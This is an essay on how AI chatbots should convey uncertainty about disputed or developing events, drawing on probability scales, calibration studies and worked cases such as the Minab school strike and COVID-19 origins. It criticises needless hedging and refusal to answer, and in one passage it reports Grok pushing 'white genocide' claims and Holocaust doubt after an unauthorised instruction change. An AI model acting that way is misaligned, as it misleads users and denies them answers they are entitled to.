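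| Decline to answer | Courts have established mass murder and expulsion, but the model won't choose between the legal definitions. | It refuses the whole subject, including the facts. |

The careful versions of these answers differ less than the positions behind them. All of them allow a model to state the killings as fact, and three allow it to explain why the courts disagreed. Strictly deferring to the most authoritative court works worst here, because the user doesn't learn that the disagreement is about the meaning of a word as well as the killers' intentions.

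A percentage would also be a poor answer, because "70% likely to be genocide" could mean that the model is unsure what the killers intended or that it is unsure which definition to use. No document from a Serb archive would settle the question of definition. The model would do better to separate the two by saying that judges did not find the necessary intent proved under the international courts' definition, while the German court, using a broader definition, found at least one man guilty of genocide.

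A model can reasonably avoid calling these crimes "genocide" in its own voice, because the term is contested. Courts have repeatedly proved murder, so that word is not contested in the same way. Replacing it with "the events of 1992" would sound more neutral but would help those who want to hide what happened.

If chatbots had existed in August 1992, the best answer to whether genocide was taking place in Bosnia would have been shorter than today's. British journalists had just filmed prisoners in the camps at Omarska and Trnopolje, so a model should have stated plainly that the camps existed and that the men in them were badly underfed. It could have attributed reports of killings to the former prisoners who made them. Nobody outside yet knew how many people had died, and investigators had not collected the orders, speeches and testimony that courts would later use to judge intent. The model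 could have explained the legal requirements for genocide and which evidence was still missing.

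## How to mark knowledge as provisional

A month after the explosion at Port Alder, a model might have strong evidence that a fuel store caught fire, weak evidence about how the fire began, and two conflicting death tolls. Its answer needs to show the reader which parts may change. Six writing devices cover most cases.

| Device | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source | "The interior ministry put the death toll at 40." | Who vouches for the claim, and what stake they have in it |
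| Dating the claim | "By 3 May, hospitals had listed 96 dead." | How old the evidence is |
| Separating settled from open parts | "An explosion destroyed the terminal. Nobody has established the cause." | Which part to rely on |
| Stating a probability | "A fuel fire is the likely cause (55–80%)." | How strongly the evidence favours one account |
| Naming the standard of proof | "The commission found reasonable grounds to believe that managers ignored warnings. No court has ruled on it." | How hard somebody has tested the claim |
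| Saying what would settle it | "Tests on metal fragments could show whether a shell hit the terminal." | What news to watch for |

Naming a source helps only if the reader knows who the source is. "Officials say 40 people died" leaves out that the officials work for a ministry with something to lose. The model should also give the date of the evidence. If a chatbot writes "as of today" above a hospital list from the first week, the list looks more recent than it is. Evidence can't settle some disputes, such as whether a Romanian population of 54% made Transylvania "predominantly" Romanian. In those cases, the model should explain that people disagree about what a word means.

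### "Nobody knows" and "I don't know"

A model's answer can be uncertain because the evidence about an event is incomplete or because the model can't recall a known fact. Nobody has publicly established who launched the missile at flight MH17, so a user who wants to know can only wait for more evidence. But if a model can't recall the date of the crash, the user can look it up in seconds.

Vague wording hides the difference between a question that is still open and one that was open when the model's training ended. Suppose a model's training ended before the Port Alder commission reported, and it tells a user that the cause of the explosion "remains unclear". The user will think that investigators are stuck, when they have finished. The model should search first. If it can't, it could write: "My information ends in May 2026, when investigators were still looking for the cause. They may have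 reported since."

Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person wording does not suit every kind of doubt, though. When historians have not settled who launched a missile, "I'm not sure who launched the missile" suggests that somebody else has published the answer.

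### The scale that US intelligence analysts use

*Words of Estimative Probability*, by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes a briefing about a foreign airfield. The briefer stated as fact that the airfield existed, then called it "almost certainly" military because the only aircraft on it were military and its buildings resembled those of known bases. Kent thought this evidence made the case about "90 percent of the way". A third statement, about what the owners might do with the airfield, had almost no evidence behind it. Kent wanted analysts to use fixed terms so that readers could tell such statements apart.

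US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale for expressing uncertainty, set out in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a different scale, from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field et al., 2010).

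| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

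Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that NATO uses a third range for "likely", 60–90%. A model learns from text that uses all these scales and from far more text that uses none, so its "likely" has no fixed meaning unless the developer defines it.

Under ICD 203, analysts should also describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and name developments that would change a judgement. They may not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The probability refers to the event, while confidence refers to the quality of the basis for the judgement.

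That distinction has proved hard to apply. According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which the government released in 2024, the directive never defined levels of confidence, agencies used different criteria, and senior readers were confused. In the paper's example, which uses invented countries, analysts can plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this. But it makes no sense for them to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence, because an analyst with a poor basis can't be almost certain. A chatbot that states "high confidence" without defining it would repeat the agencies' mistake.

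### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The IPCC gives confidence a clearer basis. Its authors work through four steps:

1. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They rate agreement as low, medium or high.
3. Where they can, they combine the two into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".
4. They add a probability from the likelihood scale only if the evidence allows one and their confidence is high or very high.

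They also have to publish a "traceable account" of how they reached each rating.

The first two steps would help a model with live events. On the evening of an explosion, a hundred websites may repeat the ministry's version, so agreement is high but evidence is limited. A model that learned from how often claims appear could easily mistake agreement for evidence. Rating them separately would make it check how many independent observations the websites contain.

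Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge. If a model has only the ministry's accusation and the opposition's, it has no grounds for giving each a 50% chance, since both could be wrong. It should say that the evidence is too limited to assign a probability. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact.

### What readers make of the words

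Readers often take these terms to mean something other than what the writer intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, but in IPCC reports it means at least 90%.

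Printing the numbers next to the words helps a lot. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability that each author might have meant. They then measured the overlap with the official range:

overlap = points in both ranges / points from the lowest end to the highest.

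If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets. A link to a table of definitions raised the average only from 32% to 39%, and fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked it. So a chatbot that uses a scale should put the numbers in the sentence, because most users won't look up the definitions.

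Negative terms cause extra trouble. Wintle and colleagues found that people disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, in which participants thought there was less scientific agreement and less evidence behind "unlikely" than behind "a small probability". The paper recommends the positive wording. For a disputed event this may have a drawback, because positive terms draw attention to reasons something might be true. "There is a small probability that a naval shell hit the terminal" could leave a reader thinking mainly about the shell.

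### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Journalists and scientists often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website.

In the first experiment, some participants read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the statement but not with the range.

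Later experiments gave broadly similar results, even for figures on immigration, which divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration already trusted the figures less, but admitting uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and giving a range of 3.7–4.1% around the figure of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but readers in the experiments thought a figure with that word was as certain as one without it.

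When the researchers combined the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number a little. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 figures, with 10,519 people. Trust in the number may have fallen slightly, but trust in its source did not. A small fall is reasonable, because people ought to rely less on an uncertain number.

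These experiments used official statistics with a known margin of error. They suggest that a model should give a death toll as a best estimate with a range when somebody has calculated one, as demographers did for Bosnia. Combining the ministry's 40 and the opposition's 200 into "between 40 and 200 people died" would wrongly suggest that somebody had counted the dead and found the true number to lie in between. The experiments are poor evidence about questions of blame, where a reader may trust a chatbot less simply because it won't condemn the other side.

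### What models do with conflict and confidence

A model could use all these devices well and still leave out that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, built a measure of how often this happens. A language model splits an answer into single claims and checks each claim against every source document. If some documents support the claim and others contradict it, the claim counts as conflicted. The main score is the share of conflicted claims, so lower is better. A second score averages, over all the claims,

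contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents).

A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. If the model has found a ministry statement blaming separatists for blowing up a terminal and an opposition statement blaming a naval shell, the claim "Separatists blew up the terminal" is conflicted. The claim "The ministry blames separatists, while the opposition blames a naval shell" is not conflicted, because each statement supports half of it.

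The researchers gave three models web pages that disagreed about a contested topic and asked for a three-paragraph report, 100 times per model. With no instructions about conflict, 51–54% of the claims were conflicted. A short instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this to 50–52%. Detailed rules, which included attributing information to its source, did no better overall, and Qwen3-32B's share rose to 56%.

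The score may understate how well those rules worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when a report attributes opposite claims to two sources, the software can split the report into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted. They also point out that their measure treats all documents equally, which would be a serious flaw for a model asked about MH17. A single Russian denial among the retrieved pages would make the launch site a conflicted claim. The model could then improve its score by adding doubt that the evidence doesn't justify, and it would get a perfect score if its answer committed to nothing.

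The measure worked better when models used it to reconsider their answers. Four models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then saw which of their claims had conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to pay attention to the evidence. The other three gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points. But one model, after correctly answering that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, changed its answer because several documents claimed that chewing it was also illegal.

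A probability is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out to be true. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but noticeably less so after post-training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reported that models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, and that when the researchers asked them to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The human ratings that developers use in post-training may be part of the cause, because the raters tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty.

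Users can't easily correct for this. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often models were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested are now old, and the questions had known answers, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot judges a week-old war.

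### What a needless hedge costs

Developers may think of hedging as the safe mistake. The expected error used earlier to measure false balance shows why it isn't. With *p* for the probability on the evidence and *q* for the reader's, it can be rewritten as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the limits of the evidence, so no wording can reduce it. Bad wording adds the term (q − p)², which is equally large whether the reader is too sure or too doubtful by the same amount.

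Suppose a chatbot calls a settled claim, with a probability of 99%, "likely". Readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment took "likely" to mean about 73% on average, so the hedge produces a squared error of 0.26², or about 0.07. If the chatbot instead states a 60% claim as fact and the reader believes it at 99%, the squared error is 0.39², or about 0.15. The overclaim is worse than a single hedge, but an answer that hedges three settled claims produces a larger total error than one that makes this overclaim.

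The formula leaves out consequences. A false accusation on the night of an explosion can get people killed, so a developer could reasonably give overclaiming more weight there. But needless doubt also harms people. Those who deny a massacre often need only to make others unsure of the true account. And if a chatbot adds "details may change" to every answer, users can't tell when the warning matters.

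The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just because they might be wrong. The same rule would suit a chatbot, provided it can show what the judgement is based on.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Suppose a user asks in early December who bombed the school and whether AI was to blame.

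The two sides' media agree on more than one might expect. PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster, blames the United States, as it would have in any case. But its article *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation as saying that the US military knew within hours that it was responsible. Those officials have no obvious reason to blame their own side falsely. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to President Trump, identifies the weapons as two Tomahawks, American cruise missiles that Iran does not have, and reports that Trump had publicly blamed Iran.

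The death toll is less certain. Erfan cites different reports of 150 to 175 deaths, including at least 123 children. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) puts the total at 168.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. PressTV and Erfan published within about a day of each other and both described a cascade of preventable failures, so they probably drew on the same Bloomberg investigation and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Erfan's headline is stronger than its article, in which AI is only one of several causes.

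Two companies with an interest in the outcome have responded. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the US military strike targets in the war, says there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, *Outlook India*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, *The Next Web*, June 2026).

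The date of each source matters too. The investigation began in March, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). In June, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (KABC, 2026) described it as in its final stages. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026). A chatbot that retrieved only the June report would tell the user to expect the findings soon.

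| Claim | How a model should treat it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A US strike hit the school and killed more than 100 children | State it plainly |
| Between 150 and 175 people died in total | Give the range and explain that reports differ |
| Old intelligence, staff cuts and reliance on AI contributed | Attribute it to officials involved in an unreleased review |
| Palantir's software was not at fault | Attribute it to Palantir |
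| What the software recommended, and who checked it | Explain that nobody has published this |
| The strike was a war crime | Explain that this depends partly on what commanders knew and checked |

A falsely certain answer might read:

> The Pentagon has confirmed that AI caused the Minab school bombing, which killed 168 people. Its targeting software chose the school and no human checked the decision.

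The first sentence presents anonymous accounts of an unreleased review as an official finding, reduces several causes to one, and gives one side's death toll as if everyone accepted it. The second sentence is invented. None of the reports supports it, but it sounds plausible because it fits a familiar story about machines at war.

An answer can also hedge so much that it becomes useless:

> Reports about an incident in Minab conflict. Iranian sources claim that a strike hit a school and caused casualties. The situation is still developing, and I can't verify the details. I suggest checking trusted news sources.

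Nothing in this answer is clearly false, but it would make a reader doubt that the school was struck. It attributes a settled claim to Iran alone, although American officials also accept it. "Still developing" might have been fair in March, but by December the phrase obscures a specific delay at the Pentagon. "I can't verify the details" confuses the model's failure to search with gaps in the evidence.

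A good answer is longer, because it includes the sources and dates that the other two leave out:

> A US missile strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 100 children. Reported total death tolls range from 150 to 175. AI may have contributed, but nobody has published evidence of how much. Officials involved in a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Palantir, which makes the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Records of what the system recommended and who checked it would do most to settle the question.

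This answer states the strike and the children's deaths as fact, so the doubt about AI's role doesn't spread to them. It attributes each disputed claim to its source and shows that Palantir has something to lose. It gives no probability that AI was to blame, because the evidence comes mostly from one set of anonymous officials and "to blame" could mean anything from supplying an old map to choosing the target.

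## How answers should change as a consensus forms

The answer about the Minab school will need rewriting if the Pentagon releases its review, but it shouldn't change just because another hundred websites repeat what Bloomberg reported. Probability theory gives a way to tell new evidence from repetition and to work out how much an answer should change.

### What one report is worth

It helps to write a probability as odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1. Bayes' rule then says that

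new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose the odds are even that a fuel fire caused the explosion at Port Alder. A local newspaper then reports that it did, and the paper is twice as likely to print this if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Nine websites then copy the report. A model that treats all ten reports as independent doubles the odds ten times and arrives at 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. The right figure is still 67%, because the websites would have copied the report whether or not it was true.

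A careful inquiry might be nine times more likely to blame a fuel fire if there was one than if there wasn't. If the odds were even beforehand, that finding alone would raise the probability of a fuel fire to 90%. A model that counts each copy of a claim as separate evidence would give more weight to nine websites that checked nothing than to a year of forensic work.

The mistake does most damage when the inquiry goes the other way.

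| Stage | Copies ignored | Copies counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 50% | 50% |
| After one report and nine copies | 67% | 99.9% |
| After an inquiry finds against a fuel fire | 18% | 99.1% |

In the right-hand column, the inquiry makes almost no difference, so an answer that is overconfident in the first week is also very hard to correct later.

An inquiry's finding is useful as evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. The Soviet Burdenko commission would have blamed the Germans for the Katyn massacre no matter who had shot the prisoners, so its finding should not have changed anyone's mind about who was responsible. The same is true of most official denials.

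A model also can't use an inquiry's findings before it reports. If the Port Alder inquiry is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, it has an even chance of raising the model's estimate from 50% to 90% or lowering it to 10%. Those average to 50%, so the pending inquiry gives the model no reason to lean either way. It should still tell the reader that the answer may soon change a lot, which isn't true of an equally uncertain claim that nobody is investigating.

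### What should move the answer at Port Alder

| What happens | How the answer should change |
|---|---|
| Fifty outlets reprint the ministry's statement | Not at all |
| A reporter visits the hospitals and counts the dead | A lot, because this is a separate observation |
| A court convicts the harbour manager after a fair trial | A lot, on the facts the conviction needed |
| The ministry admits that its death toll was too low | A lot, because it had good reason not to admit this |
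| The newspaper retracts its report about a fuel fire | Back to where it stood before the report, or further |
| Two years go by | Not at all, unless somebody was looking for evidence |

When a source retracts a report, a model should also stop counting copies of that report as evidence. If the newspaper withdraws its report because the witness never existed, the probability of a fuel fire falls from 67% to 50%, even though the nine websites still carry the story. If it withdraws the report because its reporter has found pieces of a naval shell, the probability should fall well below 50%.

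A long period without new findings can be evidence, but only if someone has been looking. Suppose investigators search the harbour for two years and find no shell fragments, though they would have had an 80% chance of finding some if a shell had hit the terminal. That result is five times as likely if there was no shell, so a model that gave the shell a 50% probability should lower it to about 17%. If the ministry instead sealed off the harbour on the first night and nobody has searched it since, the lack of fragments is no reason to change the probability.

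### Three ways to change a chatbot's answer

A chatbot already in use can give a new answer because the developer retrains the model, a search finds new pages, or someone rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions.

Retraining is the slowest way to update a model's answers, and it doesn't erase earlier accounts. Suppose 900 early articles put a disaster's death toll at 40, and 100 later ones give the commission's figure of 113. A model that learns from frequency will go on favouring 40. If ten more articles a year use the commission's figure, the two figures will appear equally often after 80 years. Developers can speed this up by giving more weight to documents with later dates, or by using post-training to teach the corrected figure directly. Both methods require someone at the company to know that the figure has changed, and for an obscure disaster probably nobody does.

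Retrieval can pick up a correction within minutes, but only if the chatbot searches and finds the right page, and searching also introduces new mistakes. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the rise to live search, which led chatbots to decline fewer questions and answer from whatever they found. Part of the increase therefore comes from questions that the older chatbots would have refused. A test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026 suggests that results have since improved, although the two tests used different questions and marking rules.

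Curated evidence helps models more than web search alone. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already judged. Web search helped some models and not others. When the researchers gave the models summaries of relevant fact-checks, accuracy rose sharply, with a best score of 0.90 out of 1. This is encouraging for claims that somebody has already checked, but most of the claims were older than the test, and no such summaries exist on the first evening of a disaster.

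New instructions can take effect within the hour, and they reach every conversation. Anthropic's notice about its own suspended models worked this way. But a company can write such instructions for only a few events, it chooses which ones, and an instruction that was right in June may be wrong by September. Bad instructions also spread just as quickly. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Days later, Grok's answers cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, then attributed this to a programming error. If a company publishes its instructions with a dated list of changes, outsiders can at least find out when an answer changed because of an edit.

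### The newest source and the best one

When a search returns two pages that disagree, the model has to pick one or explain the conflict. Publication dates are easier to compare than reliability, and *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that models rely on the dates.

The researchers invented thousands of cases in which some measure of risk rose or fell over time. They gave a model a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed in opposite directions, and asked it to predict whether the next value would be high or low. Only one source was right. In some cases, both had timestamps and the newer one was right. In others, both covered the same period, but the wrong one had an obvious defect: half of its numbers were missing, or the summary came with a note that its underlying observations were incomplete or corrupted.

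The seven models followed the newer source fairly consistently, but most did worse when they had to discount a defective one. They also tended to favour whatever came last in the prompt, regardless of its quality. They did worst when the prompt included a wrong forecast from an outside tool. Some then scored close to zero, even though they also had observations that pointed to the right answer.

This is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. The models were small (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), the data were artificial, and Carletti and colleagues tested dates and reliability separately, so no model had to choose between a new source and a reliable one. Still, the pattern would matter a great deal for a disputed event. The newest page about flight MH17 on any given day is quite likely to be a fresh denial or a reposted theory, while the judgment that deserves the most weight dates from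 2022.

Favouring newer sources is sensible when the world has changed, as with Vietnam's provinces. For a past event, the relevant date is when somebody last examined the evidence. An article published this morning that repeats the ministry's figure of 40 relies on evidence from the first evening. A chatbot could reduce this problem by tracing each figure to its origin and recording the date of origin alongside the publication date.

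Models are also inconsistent about the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that telling a model the year changed its answer about the date but hardly changed its verbs. This suggests that a model could correctly say it is 2028 when asked, yet still write that a commission "is investigating" an explosion when the commission had reported on it a year before. Software could catch some of these errors by looking for phrases such as "is expected to report" and triggering a search.

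### Before and after a correction

The British charity Full Fact (2026) tested whether chatbots pick up published corrections. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, published its own fact-checks, and asked again. Models gave wrong answers both before and after. With some fake images of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers the second time, but two other Gemini models did not.

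In another case, Full Fact examined clips claiming that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had attacked Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, live on television, and that Starmer had banned him from Britain "within hours". It judged that the speech in the video was almost certainly AI-made. After the correction, Grok fixed one of its errors about the story but made a new one.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the corrections, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two days for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Full Fact itself showed this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed,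 and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A convincing before-and-after test would need several days of answers on each side of the correction, and a comparison set of false claims that nobody corrected during that time.

Full Fact marks chatbots on consistency (giving materially the same answer over time) and separately on timeliness (reflecting current information). These can conflict. A chatbot that gave a death toll of 40 every day for ten weeks would be consistent, but wrong from the day the commission reported. Developers should want answers that stay the same until the evidence changes and then change immediately. Measuring this requires dated records of both the evidence and the answers.

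### Eleven moments in the Iran war

Such a record exists for the first week of the 2026 Iran war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they gave news published by then to models whose training had ended before the war. The models answered 42 questions that later events would settle, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and gave a probability for each. They answered five broader questions at all 11 moments, including whether the war would become global and how it might end.

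The models' accounts changed over the week. Early answers predicted a quick containment, and later ones described a long regional conflict that would wind down through exhaustion. The models also disagreed with one another, especially about politics. Before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 described diplomacy alone as unrealistic because of the American build-up. All the models' answers were steadier on economic and logistical questions.

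Each question was a fresh conversation in which the model couldn't see its earlier answers, so it was not revising its beliefs. Only the news it was given changed from one moment to the next. The coverage had grown from 158 articles to 1,787, too many to fit. The researchers put the newest articles first, cut each to at most 2,000 characters, and stopped at 480,000 characters in total, which leaves room for about 240 articles of the maximum length. By the end of the week, most of the early coverage had probably dropped out. The models' accounts may have become gloomier because the models reasoned well about the war, or because the hopeful articles were gone.

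Li and colleagues also kept every version of a story, including agency reports that several outlets had carried, and treated each as a separate article to imitate the noise that a real forecaster faces. A useful follow-up could rebuild the same news files from their archive without the copies and put the questions to the same models again. If the probabilities changed, that would mean the models had been counting repetition as evidence.

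Other work suggests that models move too little when they get new evidence. *EvolveCast* (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, examined how models update their forecasts and found the revisions typically too cautious and inconsistent. Suppose a model puts the probability of a fuel fire at 50%, then receives the inquiry's finding, which should multiply the odds by nine. If it multiplies them by only three, it ends at 75% instead of 90%. The model would still tell a reader that a fuel fire is likely, but the reader wouldn't learn how much the inquiry had added.

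A chatbot can change its answer too little in response to an inquiry and too much in response to ten copies of a press release, so a general instruction to update more, or to update less, won't help. The chatbot has to weigh different kinds of evidence differently.

### Grading old answers

Li and colleagues saved the models' answers so that later researchers could compare them with what happened. For disputed facts about the past, as opposed to forecasts, a grader would have to wait for the claims to settle. The procedure might run like this:

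1. On the day, save the question, the full answer, the model's version and the pages it retrieved.
2. Split the answer into single claims and record the probability that the wording conveys for each.
3. Have experts rate the evidence for each claim at the time.
4. When a claim settles, compare the recorded probability with the truth, using the squared error.
5. Repeat this for hundreds of claims about many events.

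A grader who looks back at one famous war tends to reward whichever chatbot was overconfident and lucky. Suppose that on the first evening the evidence justifies only 50% confidence in a proposed cause. A cautious chatbot reports 50%, while a bold one reports 95%. If the proposed cause turns out to be right, the cautious chatbot has a squared error of 0.25 and the bold one 0.0025. Over many such events, however, the bold chatbot will be right only half the time, so its average error will be about 0.45, while the cautious one's stays at 0.25.

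Grading would still have two problems. The claims that settle quickly are mostly the easy ones, so every model's grades will be too high. Some claims will also look settled at the grader's deadline when they aren't. Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event they asked about and counted it as not having occurred if it hadn't happened by the time of writing, but they warned that such an event could still happen later. A grader who had set a 1985 deadline for Katyn would have had to choose between the evidence and an official Soviet position that lasted another five years.

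### Closing too early: the origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, about seven weeks after China reported the first cases, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The next month, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". A chatbot that searched for the virus's origin that spring would have found statements in two leading journals supporting a natural origin, and very little support for a laboratory origin in any source it had reason to trust.

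The agreement was weaker than it looked. Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, which had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal published a fuller account of his interests only in June 2021. Messages released later showed that some of the scientists behind the *Nature Medicine* paper had taken the idea of a laboratory escape quite seriously a few weeks before it was published. They have said that the evidence changed their minds, which is possible. But readers in March 2020 couldn't see how recent or how contested the conclusion was.

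Many people also treated evidence that nobody had engineered the virus as if it proved the virus hadn't come from a laboratory. The *Nature Medicine* paper's best arguments concerned the virus's genome, which didn't look designed. That is strong evidence against deliberate engineering, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that a researcher caught an unmodified bat virus while collecting or storing samples.

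Technology companies then wrote the conclusion into their rules. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It stopped in May 2021, on the day President Joe Biden announced a new intelligence review. The announcement contained no evidence about where the virus came from, so if the ban was wrong that day, it was already wrong in February.

| Date | Who | Position |
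|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China | A laboratory incident is "extremely unlikely" |
| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council lean towards a natural origin with low confidence; one agency leans towards a laboratory with moderate confidence |
| January 2025 | CIA | A research-related origin is more likely, with low confidence |
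| June 2025 | WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens | The weight of available evidence suggests that the virus came from animals; nobody has been able to investigate or exclude a laboratory leak |

The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day the joint study came out that every hypothesis was still open. The CIA changed its position after reanalyzing existing intelligence, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge how much that analysis should change their views.

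Scientists found new evidence in the meantime. Studies published in 2022 showed that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, and a 2024 paper identified genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other wild animals in samples from stalls where the virus was also found. Critics answer that doctors may have looked for early cases mainly near the market, and nobody has found an infected animal from 2019. The 168 scientists surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute put the probability of a natural origin at 77% on average, which is well above 50% but too low to call the question settled.

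The WHO's advisory group asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but didn't receive them. These records would do the most to change the answer to how the pandemic began, though some may no longer exist.

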